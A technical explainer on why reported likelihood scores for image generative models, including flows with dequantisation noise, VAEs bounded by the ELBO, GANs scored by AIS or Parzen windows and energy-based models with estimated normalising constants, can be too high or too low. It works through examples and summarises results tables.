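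Importance weighting also tightens the bound, by drawing several noise values per image and averaging the ratios q/r before taking the logarithm. In the example, using two uniform draws instead of one lowers the score from 1.74 to 1.37 bits, and the score approaches 1 as the number of draws grows. The published number therefore depends on the number of draws. Ho and colleagues report 3.08 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 with 16,384 draws per image, but the same model scores 3.12 with one. Their ImageNet scores use a single draw and were 0.01 worse on a different graphics card.

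Ho and colleagues compared partly trained models of nearly equal size, which scored 3.292 with uniform noise and 3.165 with learned noise. The difference of 0.127 could come partly from a tighter bound and partly from a better-fitting density. Hoogeboom and colleagues give a way to separate the two effects by scoring each of their flows once with the ordinary bound and once with 256 draws.

| CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | Uniform noise | Autoregressive noise |
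|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, ordinary bound | 3.29 | 3.16 |
| 8-bit, 256 draws | 3.26 | 3.14 |
| 5-bit, ordinary bound | 1.65 | 1.41 |
| 5-bit, 256 draws | 1.61 | 1.39 |

The second column uses the paper's own method, in which an autoregressive network generates the noise. On 8-bit images, it lowers the ordinary bound by 0.13 and the tighter bound by 0.12. Learned noise therefore seems to help mainly by giving the flow an easier distribution to fit, though its exact share of the gain is uncertain because 256 draws close only part of the gap between the bound and the true likelihood. The benefit is larger on 5-bit images, where one step covers eight times as much of the brightness range.

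In another test, (0, 1) and (1, 0) each occur half the time, so the entropy is exactly 1 bit. A flow scored 1.11 bits with uniform noise and 1.02 with learned noise. A plain Gaussian density model scored 1.91 bits with uniform noise and 1.08 with learned noise. A flexible noise model can therefore make up for much of the weakness of a simple density.

Hoogeboom and colleagues also tried training with importance weighting, and with a faster approximation to it based on the Rényi divergence, a generalisation of the KL divergence. On 8-bit CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, each improved the result by only 0.01. In a longer comparison against the literature, they reached 3.06 with autoregressive noise and 1,000 draws, better than the 3.08 that Flow++ reached with 16,384.

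### One model scored exactly and through the bound

These experiments don't measure the true size of the reporting error, because nobody can compute Q(x) exactly for an ordinary flow. Nielsen and Winther found a family of flows that allow this. In one dimension, suppose f maps brightness to a number that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then f is the cumulative distribution function, and the probability of the whole number x is f(x + 1) − f(x). To extend this to many dimensions, they fed the network the whole-number values of earlier pixels instead of the noisy ones. Each cube then maps to a rectangular box whose volume is the probability of the image.

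PixelCNN is a flow of this type, with one layer and a density that is flat within each bin. PixelCNN++ is another, with curved densities. Nielsen and Winther added an intermediate model, a PixelCNN whose density is linear within each bin. They could train and score all three with either exact likelihoods or uniform noise.

| CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | PixelCNN | PixelCNN, sloping density | PixelCNN++ |
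|---|---|---|---|
| Trained exactly, scored exactly | 3.141 | 3.090 | 2.924 |
| Trained with noise, scored exactly | 3.141 | 3.104 | 2.944 |
| Trained with noise, scored with 1,000 draws | 3.141 | 3.126 | 2.974 |
| Trained with noise, scored with the ordinary bound | 3.141 | 3.142 | 2.993 |

For PixelCNN the bound is exact because the density is flat within each bin. For the other two models it is too high by 0.038 and 0.049, and even 1,000 draws remove less than half of the excess. Training on the bound makes these two models worse by a further 0.014 and 0.020, because keeping the density even within the bins reduces how well the network fits the data.

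The reporting error is large enough to change a ranking. The model with the sloping density is better than PixelCNN by 0.037 if scored exactly, but worse by 0.001 if scored with the bound, when both models are trained with noise.

Nielsen and Winther also trained versions in which the network received the noisy values of earlier pixels, as in most flows. These scored 3.248, 3.251 and 3.112, which is 0.107 to 0.188 worse than the exact models. Exact scoring is impossible for these versions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from a looser bound and how much from a worse model.

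They then grouped past CIFAR-10 results by scoring method. As of 2020, the best were 3.28 with uniform noise, 3.08 with learned noise and 2.80 with exact likelihoods. They took this as a sign that the gap between bound and exact value matters a lot. The controlled test supports only part of that. Uniform noise worsened PixelCNN++'s score by 0.069 in total when the rest of the model stayed the same, and by 0.188 with the usual noisy inputs, whereas the best uniform-noise and exact results differ by 0.48. Exact likelihoods for whole-number data come largely from autoregressive models, which may fit images better, so most of that difference probably doesn't come from the scoring method.

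In a further experiment, a stack of four PixelCNN layers had an exact NLL of 3.012. A second stack, which rotated the image between layers, also scored 3.012, with learned noise. The second score is an upper bound, so that stack's true NLL can't be higher than the first's and is probably lower.

### Flows since late 2024

The scores above are out of date. Flows received little attention for several years after Flow++, until networks based on the transformer, the architecture behind language models, made them competitive again.

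Zhai and colleagues report 2.99 bits per dimension for TarFlow on ImageNet64, against 3.69 for Flow++. They went back to uniform noise in both training and evaluation, with a width of 1/128 because their pixels run from −1 to 1. Guth and colleagues list TarFlow as "normalized", which is right for its density, but 2.99 is an upper bound on the NLL of whole-number images. The exact NLL could be lower but not higher, so TarFlow's lead over models with exact scores is at least as large as reported. Zhai and colleagues list Routing Transformer, an autoregressive model, at 3.43, so TarFlow beats it by at least 0.44 if both used the same version of ImageNet64.

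Jet also uses uniform noise in both phases, and Kolesnikov and colleagues list dropping learned noise as one of their simplifications. They report 3.66 on ImageNet64, just ahead of Flow++ at 3.69, but they used the newer version of the dataset, which is easier. Ho and colleagues compare Flow++ with models scored on the older version, which suggests that they used it too. If so, Jet's lead of 0.03 may come entirely from the easier data. On ImageNet32, Jet was behind Flow++, at 3.93 against 3.86, except when it was first trained on a much larger collection of photographs.

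Kolesnikov and colleagues also warn that rounding can make the likelihood look too good. Graphics processors often multiply numbers in half precision, which can wipe out most of the noise. In bfloat16, a common half-precision format, numbers between 128 and 256 are a whole unit apart, so a brightness of 130.37 becomes 130. The data are then whole numbers again, and a density can spike at those values. Kolesnikov's team avoided this by using full precision for the steps that split and merge the image.

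The choice of noise is not settled for diffusion models either. In *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) describe adding noise to whole-number data as standard practice. But they note that diffusion models train on Gaussian noise, and that scoring them with uniform noise worsens the reported likelihood. They add that learned noise needs an extra training stage, which takes a lot of compute and is hard to optimise.

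A flow's likelihood score and its sample images may come from different models. TarFlow did not produce sensible images when trained with uniform noise, so Zhai and colleagues trained separate versions with Gaussian noise for image generation. The best standard deviation was about 0.05, compared with 0.002 for the uniform noise, so the likelihoods of these versions are for much noisier data. Gaussian noise of that size has a differential entropy of −2.27 bits per dimension, and an image plus independent noise can't have lower entropy than the noise alone. After the 7-bit conversion for pixels between −1 and 1, even a perfect model of the noisy images would average at least 4.73 bits per dimension, which can't be compared with the 2.99 for uniform noise.

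TarFlow's successors have moved further from pixel likelihoods. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trains one flow on a range of Gaussian noise levels, then removes the noise from its samples in several steps. The smallest noise level is 0.01, because the unbounded likelihood makes training unstable at lower levels. Both this paper and *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) use Fréchet Inception Distance to compare their flows with other models. *STARFlow* models latent codes instead of pixels.

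## Upper bounds from latent-variable models, and how to measure their looseness

The published NLL of a latent-variable model is usually an upper bound, as it is for a flow scored on noisy pixels. For latent-variable models of handwritten digit images, measured gaps between the bound and the actual NLL range from about 1 nat to more than 200.

### The evidence lower bound and its gap

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). To generate an image, a VAE draws a list of hidden numbers z from a simple distribution q(z), usually a standard Gaussian. It then passes them through a neural network, the decoder, which outputs a distribution q(x | z) over images. The probability of an image is

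q(x) = ∫ q(z) q(x | z) dz.

For almost every z, q(x | z) is practically zero, because most settings of the hidden numbers produce some other image. The posterior q(z | x) gives weight to the few settings that matter, but it has no usable formula. A second network, the encoder, therefore takes an image x and outputs an approximate posterior r(z | x), typically a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each hidden number.

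Write q(x, z) for q(z) q(x | z). For any z, q(x) = q(x, z)/q(z | x), so

log q(x) = log [q(x, z)/r(z | x)] + log [r(z | x)/q(z | x)].

The left side doesn't contain z, so it stays the same when we average both sides over values of z drawn from the encoder:

log q(x) = average of log [q(x, z)/r(z | x)] + KL divergence from r(z | x) to q(z | x).

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It contains only distributions with known formulas, so researchers can estimate it by drawing z from the encoder. The second term contains the unknown posterior, but it can't be negative. The negative ELBO is therefore above the NLL by exactly this second term, the gap, which is zero only if the encoder's distribution equals the posterior. Averaged over test data, the gap is the reporting error, so the published number mixes the quality of the model with the quality of its encoder. The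 encoder plays no part in generating images, and someone who only wants samples can delete it. (It does matter for compression, because a sender using a method called bits-back coding needs the encoder, and the gap adds to the file size.)

For example, let z be standard normal and let x, given z, be normal with mean z and variance 1. Then x is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and the posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. Suppose the data really do follow this distribution. The model is then perfect, and its exact NLL equals the differential entropy, 1.766 nats. An encoder with the right mean but a variance of 1 has a gap of

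½ × (2 − 1 − ln 2) = 0.153 nats, or 0.22 bits,

where the 2 is the ratio of the encoder's variance to the posterior's. The published bound would be 1.919 nats. A rival model without hidden variables, which takes x to be normal with variance 3, has an exact NLL of 1.802. It appears to win by 0.12 nats although it fits the data worse. Correcting the encoder's variance would reverse the ranking without any change to the model.

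### What the gap consists of

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the gap into two parts. The approximation gap remains even when each image gets the best possible Gaussian, because the true posteriors are not exactly Gaussian. The amortisation gap is the extra loss from using one network to produce the Gaussians for all images. To measure the two parts, they optimised a Gaussian separately for each image and estimated the true log-likelihood with the sampling methods described below.

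| Training images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 |
| CIFAR-10, reduced to 3 bits | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 |

The gap was larger for harder images, and most of the increase came from the encoder network. A larger encoder reduced the total gap only slightly, to 2.56 on MNIST and 6.74 on Fashion-MNIST.

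Cremer and colleagues also trained VAEs with a more flexible encoder distribution, built from a flow. On the CIFAR-10 images, the flow VAE had a negative ELBO of 864.28 nats, compared with 869.12 for the VAE with a Gaussian encoder, so it seemed better by almost 5 nats. But the estimated NLL was 820.56 nats for the flow VAE and 816.90 for the Gaussian VAE, which makes the Gaussian VAE better by almost 4 nats. The comparison used only 100 training images, but it shows that upper bounds can rank two models in the wrong order even when one team computes both bounds on the same data.

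A small approximation gap may also result from training. The decoder and encoder train together, so the decoder can learn posteriors that the encoder can match. On MNIST, the best Gaussian approximations left a gap of 1.43 nats for the VAE trained with a Gaussian encoder and 24.6 nats for the VAE trained with a flexible encoder. The gap measured on one VAE therefore can't be used as a correction for another.

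Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, measured the gap for a model of how the drug theophylline rises and falls in the blood of 12 patients. Each patient has only three hidden variables, so numerical integration gives the likelihood almost to machine precision. The best Gaussians would have left a total gap of 0.06 nats across all the patients, but the encoder added another 3.16. When Rohleff and Schropp optimised each patient's Gaussian directly, without a network, about 2.5 nats still remained because the optimiser's fixed step size kept it from settling on the best values.

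Their results allow a comparison of three training runs on the same data.

| Training run | NLL, in nats | Negative ELBO, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ELBO, with encoder | 167.97 | 171.19 |
| Trained on the ELBO, without encoder | 167.88 | 170.42 |
| Trained towards the exact likelihood, with encoder | 167.83 | 169.94 |

The models' NLLs differ by at most 0.14 nats, but their bounds differ by up to 1.25 nats. About nine-tenths of that larger difference arises because some bounds are looser than others. *Generative Models* (2026) warns more generally that a better ELBO does not guarantee a better log-likelihood.

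### Averaging several draws

Importance weighting, which tightens the bound for flows with noisy pixels, does the same for VAEs. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) introduced this use. Each of the K values of z drawn from the encoder has a weight

w = q(x, z)/r(z | x).

The logarithm of the average weight over K draws replaces the ELBO, which is the special case K = 1. Increasing K never loosens the bound, and the bound approaches the true log-likelihood as K grows.

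The average weight is an unbiased estimate of q(x), because the expected weight is ∫ r(z | x) × q(x, z)/r(z | x) dz = ∫ q(x, z) dz = q(x). Its logarithm, however, is a biased estimate of log q(x), again because of Jensen's inequality. Suppose an estimate is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true probability. The estimate is correct on average, but its logarithm is off by either −1 or +0.585 bits. These errors average to −0.21 bits because the logarithm falls faster below the true value than it rises above it, so the reported NLL is 0.21 bits too high on average.

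An expansion in *Censor Dependent Variational Inference* (2025) shows that, for small errors, the bias is about half the variance of the estimate divided by the square of its mean. The variance of an average of K weights is proportional to 1/K, so the bias also shrinks as 1/K once K is large. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026) proves that both the bias and the variance of the log-likelihood estimate fall at this rate. In the example with one hidden variable, the gap is 0.153 nats with one draw, 0.052 with two and 0.008 with ten.

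A single NLL estimate can still be too low, making the model look better than it is, but seldom by much. A positive random variable exceeds e^b times its mean with probability at most e^−b, so the estimated NLL for any one image is more than 5 nats too low less than 0.7% of the time.

The method becomes far less efficient when there are many hidden variables. With 50 independent copies of the example's hidden variable, the ELBO's gap is 50 × 0.153 = 7.7 nats. The variance of a single weight, relative to its squared mean, rises from 0.15 to about 1,300 with 50 copies and about 3 trillion with 200. Most of the probability then comes from rare draws with very large weights, and a sample that misses them greatly underestimates q(x). The looseness of the bound thus depends on the encoder and the number of hidden variables as well as on K.

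This argument assumes that the weights are exact. Some newer models have to estimate the density inside each weight, for instance by solving a differential equation and sampling part of the result. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for language models based on continuous diffusion, shows that this can make the reported NLL too low. If every log-weight has Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance ν, the reported NLL tends to the true NLL minus ν/2 as K grows. With a standard deviation of 2 nats, the limit is 2 nats too low. The reported NLL keeps falling as K increases, as a tightening bound would, but it drops below the true value. *Open CDLM* recommends measuring the noise by repeating the density estimate at the same hidden values.

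### Bounds from the other side

An upper bound on the NLL doesn't by itself show how loose it is. A lower bound on the same NLL would, and researchers have proposed several. *Tight Bounds on Jensen's Gap* (Mazur, Kościelniak and Struski, 2025) starts from an inequality that Struski and colleagues published in 2023. If X and Y are two independent weights, the gap is at most the logarithm of the average of Y/X. In the worked example, this bound on the gap is infinite because the encoder is wider than the posterior and some weights are so close to zero that the average of 1/X doesn't exist. Replacing each weight with the average of several makes the bound finite.

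Mazur and colleagues improve on the inequality by using more information about how the weights vary. Their method works best when the logarithm of the averaged weights is close to Gaussian. If it is exactly Gaussian, the gap is half the variance of that logarithm. They tested the method on VAEs and on importance-weighted autoencoders, which train on the bound with several draws. For importance-weighted autoencoders on MNIST, it gave a tighter limit than the 2023 inequality on every image that caused no numerical problems. On the house numbers of SVHN, it gave a tighter limit for 46% of images when the model had trained with 5 draws and 37% with 10. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the share was under 1% for every model. They also caution that the values they compute may not be strict bounds, because they estimate the averages in their formulas from samples.

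### Annealed importance sampling

Importance weighting goes from the encoder's distribution to the posterior in a single step, and the weights vary wildly if the two are far apart. Annealed importance sampling (AIS) divides the step into many small ones. For an image x, it uses a series of functions

f_t(z) = q(z) × q(x | z)^β_t,

where β_t rises gradually from 0 to 1. At 0 the function is the distribution from which the model draws its hidden numbers, known as the prior. At 1 it is q(x, z), which is proportional to the posterior and has q(x) as its integral.

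A chain starts with a value of z drawn from the prior and a weight of 1. At each stage, the program multiplies the weight by f_t(z)/f_{t−1}(z), which is q(x | z) to the power β_t − β_{t−1}. It then moves z by a random step that leaves the distribution proportional to f_t unchanged. The expected final weight is exactly q(x). This holds even if the steps are too small for z to reach the region of the posterior, although the weights then vary more. Researchers run several chains, average the final weights and take the logarithm.

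In the worked example at x = 4, the posterior is centred on 2 and the prior on 0. If we draw z from the prior with no intermediate stage, the variance of a weight is 15.6 times its squared mean. Adding one intermediate stage at β = ½ reduces this ratio to 6.1, assuming that the move produces a fresh draw from the intermediate distribution. Practical applications use hundreds or thousands of stages.

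AIS still gives the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, so its NLL for a VAE is too high on average. Among methods that overestimate the NLL on average, the one with the lowest average NLL is the most accurate. Cremer and colleagues therefore computed both an AIS estimate and an importance-weighted estimate and kept whichever gave the lower NLL. For an energy-based model, researchers use AIS to estimate the normalising constant instead, and the same bias makes the NLL too low on average.

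### Trapping the true value on simulated data

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, showed how to measure the error of AIS. A chain that starts from an exact posterior draw and runs backwards to the prior gives an unbiased estimate of 1/q(x). The logarithm of that estimate is too low on average, as before. Since the logarithm of 1/q(x) is the NLL, the backward chain underestimates the NLL on average, while the forward chain overestimates it. With high probability, the true NLL lies between the two estimates, or at most slightly outside them.

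Bidirectional Monte Carlo measures the error on images that the model itself generated, because it needs an exact draw from the posterior over z given the image. For a real photograph, such a draw is as hard to obtain as the likelihood, but simulating an image provides one. When the researcher draws z from the prior and then x from the decoder, that z is an exact draw from the posterior given x.

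Using this check, Cremer and colleagues found that the two estimates were within 0.1 nats of each other on simulated MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, and within 1 nat on simulated 3-bit CIFAR-10 images. If AIS is about as accurate on real images as on simulated ones, AIS error is therefore unlikely to explain differences of several nats between their models. That assumption is weakest for a poor model, because its samples look least like the data.

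### Parzen window scores

Some image generators have neither an encoder nor a density. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a decoder to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The decoder adds no noise to its output, so if it maps 50 hidden numbers to 784 pixels, its images lie on a surface of at most 50 dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of all images, and the density is zero everywhere else.

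For several years, researchers estimated likelihoods for such models with a Parzen window, also called a kernel density estimate. *Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (Bengio, Yao and Cho, 2014) describes the procedure. Researchers draw samples from the model, often 10,000, place a Gaussian of fixed width on each, and average the Gaussians to get a density. They choose the width on separate validation data, then score the test images under the resulting density.

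The result is a K-sample estimate in which z comes from the prior instead of an encoder, and the width of the Gaussians serves as the decoder's noise. It therefore also overestimates the NLL on average, and the error shrinks very slowly as K grows. Bengio and colleagues tried a more efficient variant on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple energy-based network, with black-and-white MNIST digits. The estimated NLL was 233 nats with 10,000 samples and 170 with 150,000, whereas the AIS estimate was 64. On a network with only five hidden units, 30,000 samples were enough to get within 0.5 nats of the exact value.

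Theis and colleagues showed that Parzen scores can also give an absurd ranking. Authors usually published these scores as log-likelihoods, so higher is better. On MNIST, a GAN scored 225 nats, and real training images, treated as a model's samples, scored 243. Theis and colleagues then grouped the training images into 10,000 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treated each cluster's average image as a sample. These averages scored 313, well above the real images, which come from the true distribution. The k-means model's actual log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it gives zero density to every image that isn't one of its 10,000 averages.

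The k-means model scores higher than the true distribution because its estimation error is much smaller. It contains only 10,000 different images, and 10,000 random draws include about 63% of them. The true distribution contains far more digits than any sample can represent, so most test images have no close neighbour in the sample and receive far too little density. The k-means images are also averages of similar digits, and such an average tends to lie closer to a new digit than any one of those digits does. Parzen scores therefore penalise variety, so we can't use them to rank models.

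### Six models on MNIST

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, compared these estimators on the same models. Using a common design, they trained a VAE, a GAN and a generative moment matching network (GMMN), which learns by matching average features of its samples to those of the data. Each had a small version with 10 latent variables and a large one with 50, making six models in all. To give every model a density, they added Gaussian noise of a fixed width to the decoder's output.

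AIS used 16 chains and 10,000 intermediate distributions for each image. The importance-weighted estimate used 200,000 draws and the Parzen estimate a million samples, which took about the same computing time. The table gives the results as NLLs in nats on 1,000 test images. The values are negative because they come from densities on pixels between 0 and 1. The second column gives the difference between forward and backward AIS on simulated images.

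| Model | Forward–backward difference | AIS | Importance weighting | Parzen window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 hidden numbers | 1.5 | −991.4 | −826.3 | −351.2 |
| VAE, 10 | 0.8 | −705.4 | −486.5 | −408.7 |
| GAN, 50 | 10.0 | −627.3 | – | −300.3 |
| GMMN, 50 | 1.1 | −593.5 | – | −277.2 |
| GMMN, 10 | 0.6 | −346.7 | – | −262.7 |
| GAN, 10 | 0.9 | −328.8 | – | −259.7 |

AIS gives the lowest NLL in every row, so it is the most accurate of the three. Its error on simulated images is at most about 10 nats, much less than most of the differences between models. Relative to AIS, the Parzen scores are too high by 69 to 640 nats, and the error is largest for the best model. The large VAE is better than the small one by 286 nats under AIS, but worse by 57 under the Parzen estimate. The Parzen estimate also reduces the difference between the two GMMNs from 247 nats to 14.

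Importance weighting ranked the two VAEs correctly, but its estimates were still off by 165 and 219 nats. Such errors matter most in a table that mixes estimators. For example, the small VAE's importance-weighted figure of −486.5 is worse than the AIS figures for the large GAN and the large GMMN, but its AIS figure is better than both.

The encoder caused much of the error. The importance-weighted estimate was off by at least 33 nats on the training images, far less than on the test images. During the large VAE's training, the importance-weighted estimate began to worsen after 200 passes through the data, while the AIS estimate stayed steady. Wu and colleagues concluded that the encoder was overfitting more than the model. An ELBO on held-out data can therefore make a model look as if it has stopped generalising when only its encoder has.

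Errors were smaller on black-and-white MNIST, the version that most VAE papers of the time used, but the importance-weighted NLL was still at least 1 nat too high. That was about half the difference between two leading models of the period, one that ignored the arrangement of the pixels and one that used it. Starting the AIS chains from the encoder's distribution instead of the prior gave about the same accuracy with a tenth of the intermediate distributions.

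### The choice of noise in the decoder

A better estimator doesn't make two models' NLLs comparable if only one of their decoders can vary its noise width. All six models had the same noise width for every pixel. Wu and colleagues also trained a VAE whose decoder could choose the width for each pixel and each image, and its NLL was −2,200 nats or lower, against −991 for the large VAE. They explain that such a decoder can lower the NLL by narrowing the noise on pixels near the border, which are always close to black. For example, if 500 of the 784 pixels never vary, reducing the standard deviation of their noise from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the NLL by 500 × ln 10, or about 1,150 nats.

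This is a real improvement in the density, with no reporting error. But it comes almost entirely from parts of the image that contain no digit, so the difference of 1,200 nats is weak evidence of which model has learned handwriting better.

The evaluator has to choose the noise for a GAN, because it isn't part of the trained model. *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues, 2020) calls Gaussian noise a rather arbitrary choice and notes that lossless compression figures for GANs can reach absurd values such as 10^14 bits per dimension. Wu and colleagues tested whether the choice could explain the GANs' poor results by picking the best noise width for each image, which gives the GAN more freedom than any legitimate model of this type would have. This improved the GANs and GMMNs by 39 to 79 nats on validation images. The large GAN was 364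 nats behind the large VAE, so the noise can't account for most of the difference.

Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, applied AIS to much stronger GANs. StyleGAN-XL, which produces very realistic pictures, scored 7.27 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, where a uniform distribution over pixel values scores 8. Friedman and Weiss list a diffusion model at 2.99 and conclude that GANs are poor density models. But the GAN's figure is an upper bound, so the true NLL of StyleGAN-XL with the added noise could be lower than 7.27. To save computation, they used 4 chains and 500 steps, far fewer than Wu and colleagues. A different noise width would also give a different model with a different NLL.

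## Estimates from energy-based models

The NLL of an energy-based model has two parts:

NLL = average energy + log Z.

The network outputs the energy of each image directly, so the first term is exact, but the normalising constant Z is hard to compute. Because Z is the same for every image, an error in log Z shifts every score by the same amount. The shift doesn't change the order of the images, and averaging over a larger test set doesn't reduce it.

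A small error in bits per dimension can correspond to an enormous error in Z. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 values, so an error of 0.05 bits per dimension is 614 bits per image, or a factor of 2^614 (about 10^185) in Z. Estimating Z even to within that factor is hard, because Z sums over about 10^29,592 possible images.

### Models that are assumed to be normalised

Some methods train the network so that exp(−E(x)) already sums or integrates to roughly 1. Researchers then report the average energy as the NLL, without a log Z term. If Z is the actual sum, the normalised model is q(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, so E(x) = −log q(x) − log Z. Averaging over the data gives

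reported number = entropy + KL divergence − log Z.

The reporting error is therefore −log Z. The reported negative log-likelihood is too high when Z is below 1 and too low when Z is above 1. It falls below the entropy when log Z exceeds the KL divergence, as happened with the uniform model of the four-symbol source when its "probabilities" summed to 1.25.

The two errors can also cancel. If the uniform model's scores summed to 1.19, its computed negative log-likelihood would be 1.75 bits, equal to the entropy of the source, even though the model has learned nothing about the source.

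### The direction of the sampling error

Other researchers estimate Z by sampling, usually with annealed importance sampling (AIS). As with latent-variable models, the estimate is unbiased but its logarithm is too low on average. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2014) explain in *Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing* why this tends to make the NLL too low rather than too high, since log Z is added when computing the NLL.

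For a latent-variable model, sampling estimates the probability of the image, so an underestimate makes the model look worse than it is. Murray and Salakhutdinov, in *Evaluating probabilities under high-dimensional latent variable models*, suggested using this property as a probabilistic bound. For an energy-based model, sampling estimates Z, which is in the denominator of the probability, so an underestimate makes the model look better than it is. Burda and colleagues note that researchers often cite this difference as a reason to prefer latent-variable models.

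The uniform model with energy 0 for each of four symbols has Z = 4. Suppose a sampling method estimates Z as 2 or 6 with equal chance, which is correct on average. The reported NLL is then 1.00 or 2.58 bits, averaging 1.79 instead of the true 2.00. On average, the uniform model would look almost as good as the better model, which scores 1.78.

Large errors are also more likely to make the NLL too low than too high. An unbiased estimate of Z is seldom many times too high, so the NLL is seldom much too high, but unbiasedness doesn't limit how often either is far too low. Burda and colleagues warn that AIS can make an energy-based model look tens of nats better than it is, with little indication that anything is wrong.

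For example, suppose a model scores images of 20 black-or-white pixels, of which there are 2^20, or about a million. It gives every image a score of 1, except for one that scores 2^30. Z is just over 2^30, so every ordinary image has an NLL of about 30 bits. To estimate Z, a researcher draws 1,000 images at random, averages their scores and multiplies by 2^20. The chance of drawing the exceptional image is about one in a thousand. If the sample misses it, the estimate of Z is exactly 2^20, and the estimated NLL of an ordinary image is 20 bits. Repeated runs nearly always give this same wrong answer, so close agreement between runs is weak evidence of accuracy.

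Some models have both kinds of error. The top two layers of a deep belief network form an energy-based model, and the image depends on them through further hidden variables. Researchers have to estimate Z for the top layers, which tends to make the NLL too low. They also have to estimate a sum over hidden variables for each image, which tends to make the NLL too high. The "≈ 84.55" for such a network in the MNIST table of *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* could therefore be too low or too high.

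### Reverse annealing

Burda and colleagues designed the Reverse AIS Estimator (RAISE) so that it would tend to underestimate the log-likelihood rather than overestimate it. RAISE replaces the energy-based model with a similar model that is normalised, which they call the annealing model. This is the distribution of the images that AIS produces when it starts from a simple distribution and moves through the intermediate ones. The annealing model is a latent-variable model whose hidden variables include the earlier states of the chain, and it approaches the original model as the number of steps grows.

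To score a test image v, the program starts at v and runs the chain backwards to the simple distribution. Let f_k be the unnormalised probability at stage k, where f_K is the original model's, and let Z₀ be the known constant of the simple distribution. The weight starts at f_K(v)/Z₀. At each step the program moves to a new state x_k and multiplies the weight by f_k(x_k)/f_{k+1}(x_k), so it never needs the unknown Z. The average weight over many chains is an unbiased estimate of the annealing model's probability of v, so the estimated NLL is too high on average.

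Burda and colleagues tested RAISE on restricted Boltzmann machines small enough for an exact calculation of Z, and its estimates were close to the true values. On full-size machines and deeper networks, its estimates were close to those from AIS. AIS tends to give an NLL that is too low and RAISE one that is too high, so Burda and colleagues take the agreement as an encouraging sign that both are nearly right.

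However, the guarantee covers only the annealing model. In the 20-pixel example, a short annealing run would almost never find the exceptional image, so the annealing model would be nearly uniform. RAISE would report about 20 bits for an ordinary image, which is right for the annealing model but 10 bits too low for the original. AIS would also report 20 bits, so both methods would give the same wrong answer. Burda and colleagues acknowledge that RAISE can fail like this if annealing removes a defect of the original model. But because the annealing model is normalised, its expected NLL can't be below the entropy of the data, so RAISE can give an impossibly good score only by chance.

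### Learning the constant with a classifier

In maximum-likelihood training, log Z can't be treated as a free parameter, because lowering it would reduce the loss without limit. Noise-contrastive estimation avoids this by training a classifier instead. Gao, Nijkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Flow Contrastive Estimation of Energy-Based Models*, describe the standard version. The model's density is q(x) = exp(−E(x) − c), where c is a free parameter that stands for log Z. The researcher mixes real data with equally many samples from a noise distribution n(x) of known density. The model then has to tell them apart, using

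probability that x is real = q(x)/(q(x) + n(x)).

If c is too low, q(x) is too large everywhere and the classifier overestimates the probability that a sample is data. In the four-symbol example with uniform noise, A makes up half of the data and a quarter of the noise, so two-thirds of all As are real. A model with the correct relative probabilities but a total of 1.25 would give a share of 71%. This error increases the classification loss, so training raises c.

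This works poorly when the noise is very different from the data. Suppose a real image is 2^100 times as probable under the data distribution as under the noise. The classifier then assigns a probability of almost 1 to the image being real, and would still do so if c were wrong by 10 bits. Such an error hardly changes the loss, so training can't correct it. Gao and colleagues therefore want noise that is close to the data. They found that even samples from a flow fitted to the data were too easy to distinguish from real images, so they kept training the flow alongside the energy-based model to make the classification harder.

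The learned c can be too high or too low, so the resulting NLL is not a bound in either direction.

### Dual score matching

Guth and colleagues train an energy network through its derivatives. They add Gaussian noise of variance t to an image x, which gives a noisy image y. The network's output U(y, t) should equal minus the log-density of noisy images at that noise level. Its gradient with respect to the image doesn't depend on Z, and the first loss is

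average of ‖∇U(y, t) − (y − x)/t‖².

The vector y − x is the added noise, so a network that minimises this loss learns to remove noise, as a diffusion model does.

This loss alone can't determine the energy if the data form separate clusters, or modes. Adding a constant to the energy throughout one cluster changes the energy's gradient only in the gap between clusters, where there are hardly any training examples.

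Guth and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Nearly all samples fall into two groups, about 32 and 126 units from the centre. After training on 100,000 samples with the first loss, the network's gradients were accurate where there were data, but its energy difference between the two groups was wrong and depended on the random starting weights. Adjusting Z can't correct this error, because it shifts the energies of both groups equally.

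The second loss uses the derivative with respect to the noise variance:

average of [∂U/∂t − d/(2t) + ‖y − x‖²/(2t²)]²,

where d is the number of dimensions. The target comes from the density of the noise. Given x, minus the log-density of y is ‖y − x‖²/(2t) + (d/2) ln(2πt), and its derivative with respect to t is d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²).

With enough noise the clusters merge, so the energies of two clusters can be compared along a path that starts in one cluster, moves to higher noise, crosses to the other cluster, and returns to low noise. Training examples exist all along this path, so the two losses together determine the difference in energy. Training uses a weighted sum of both losses over a wide range of noise levels.

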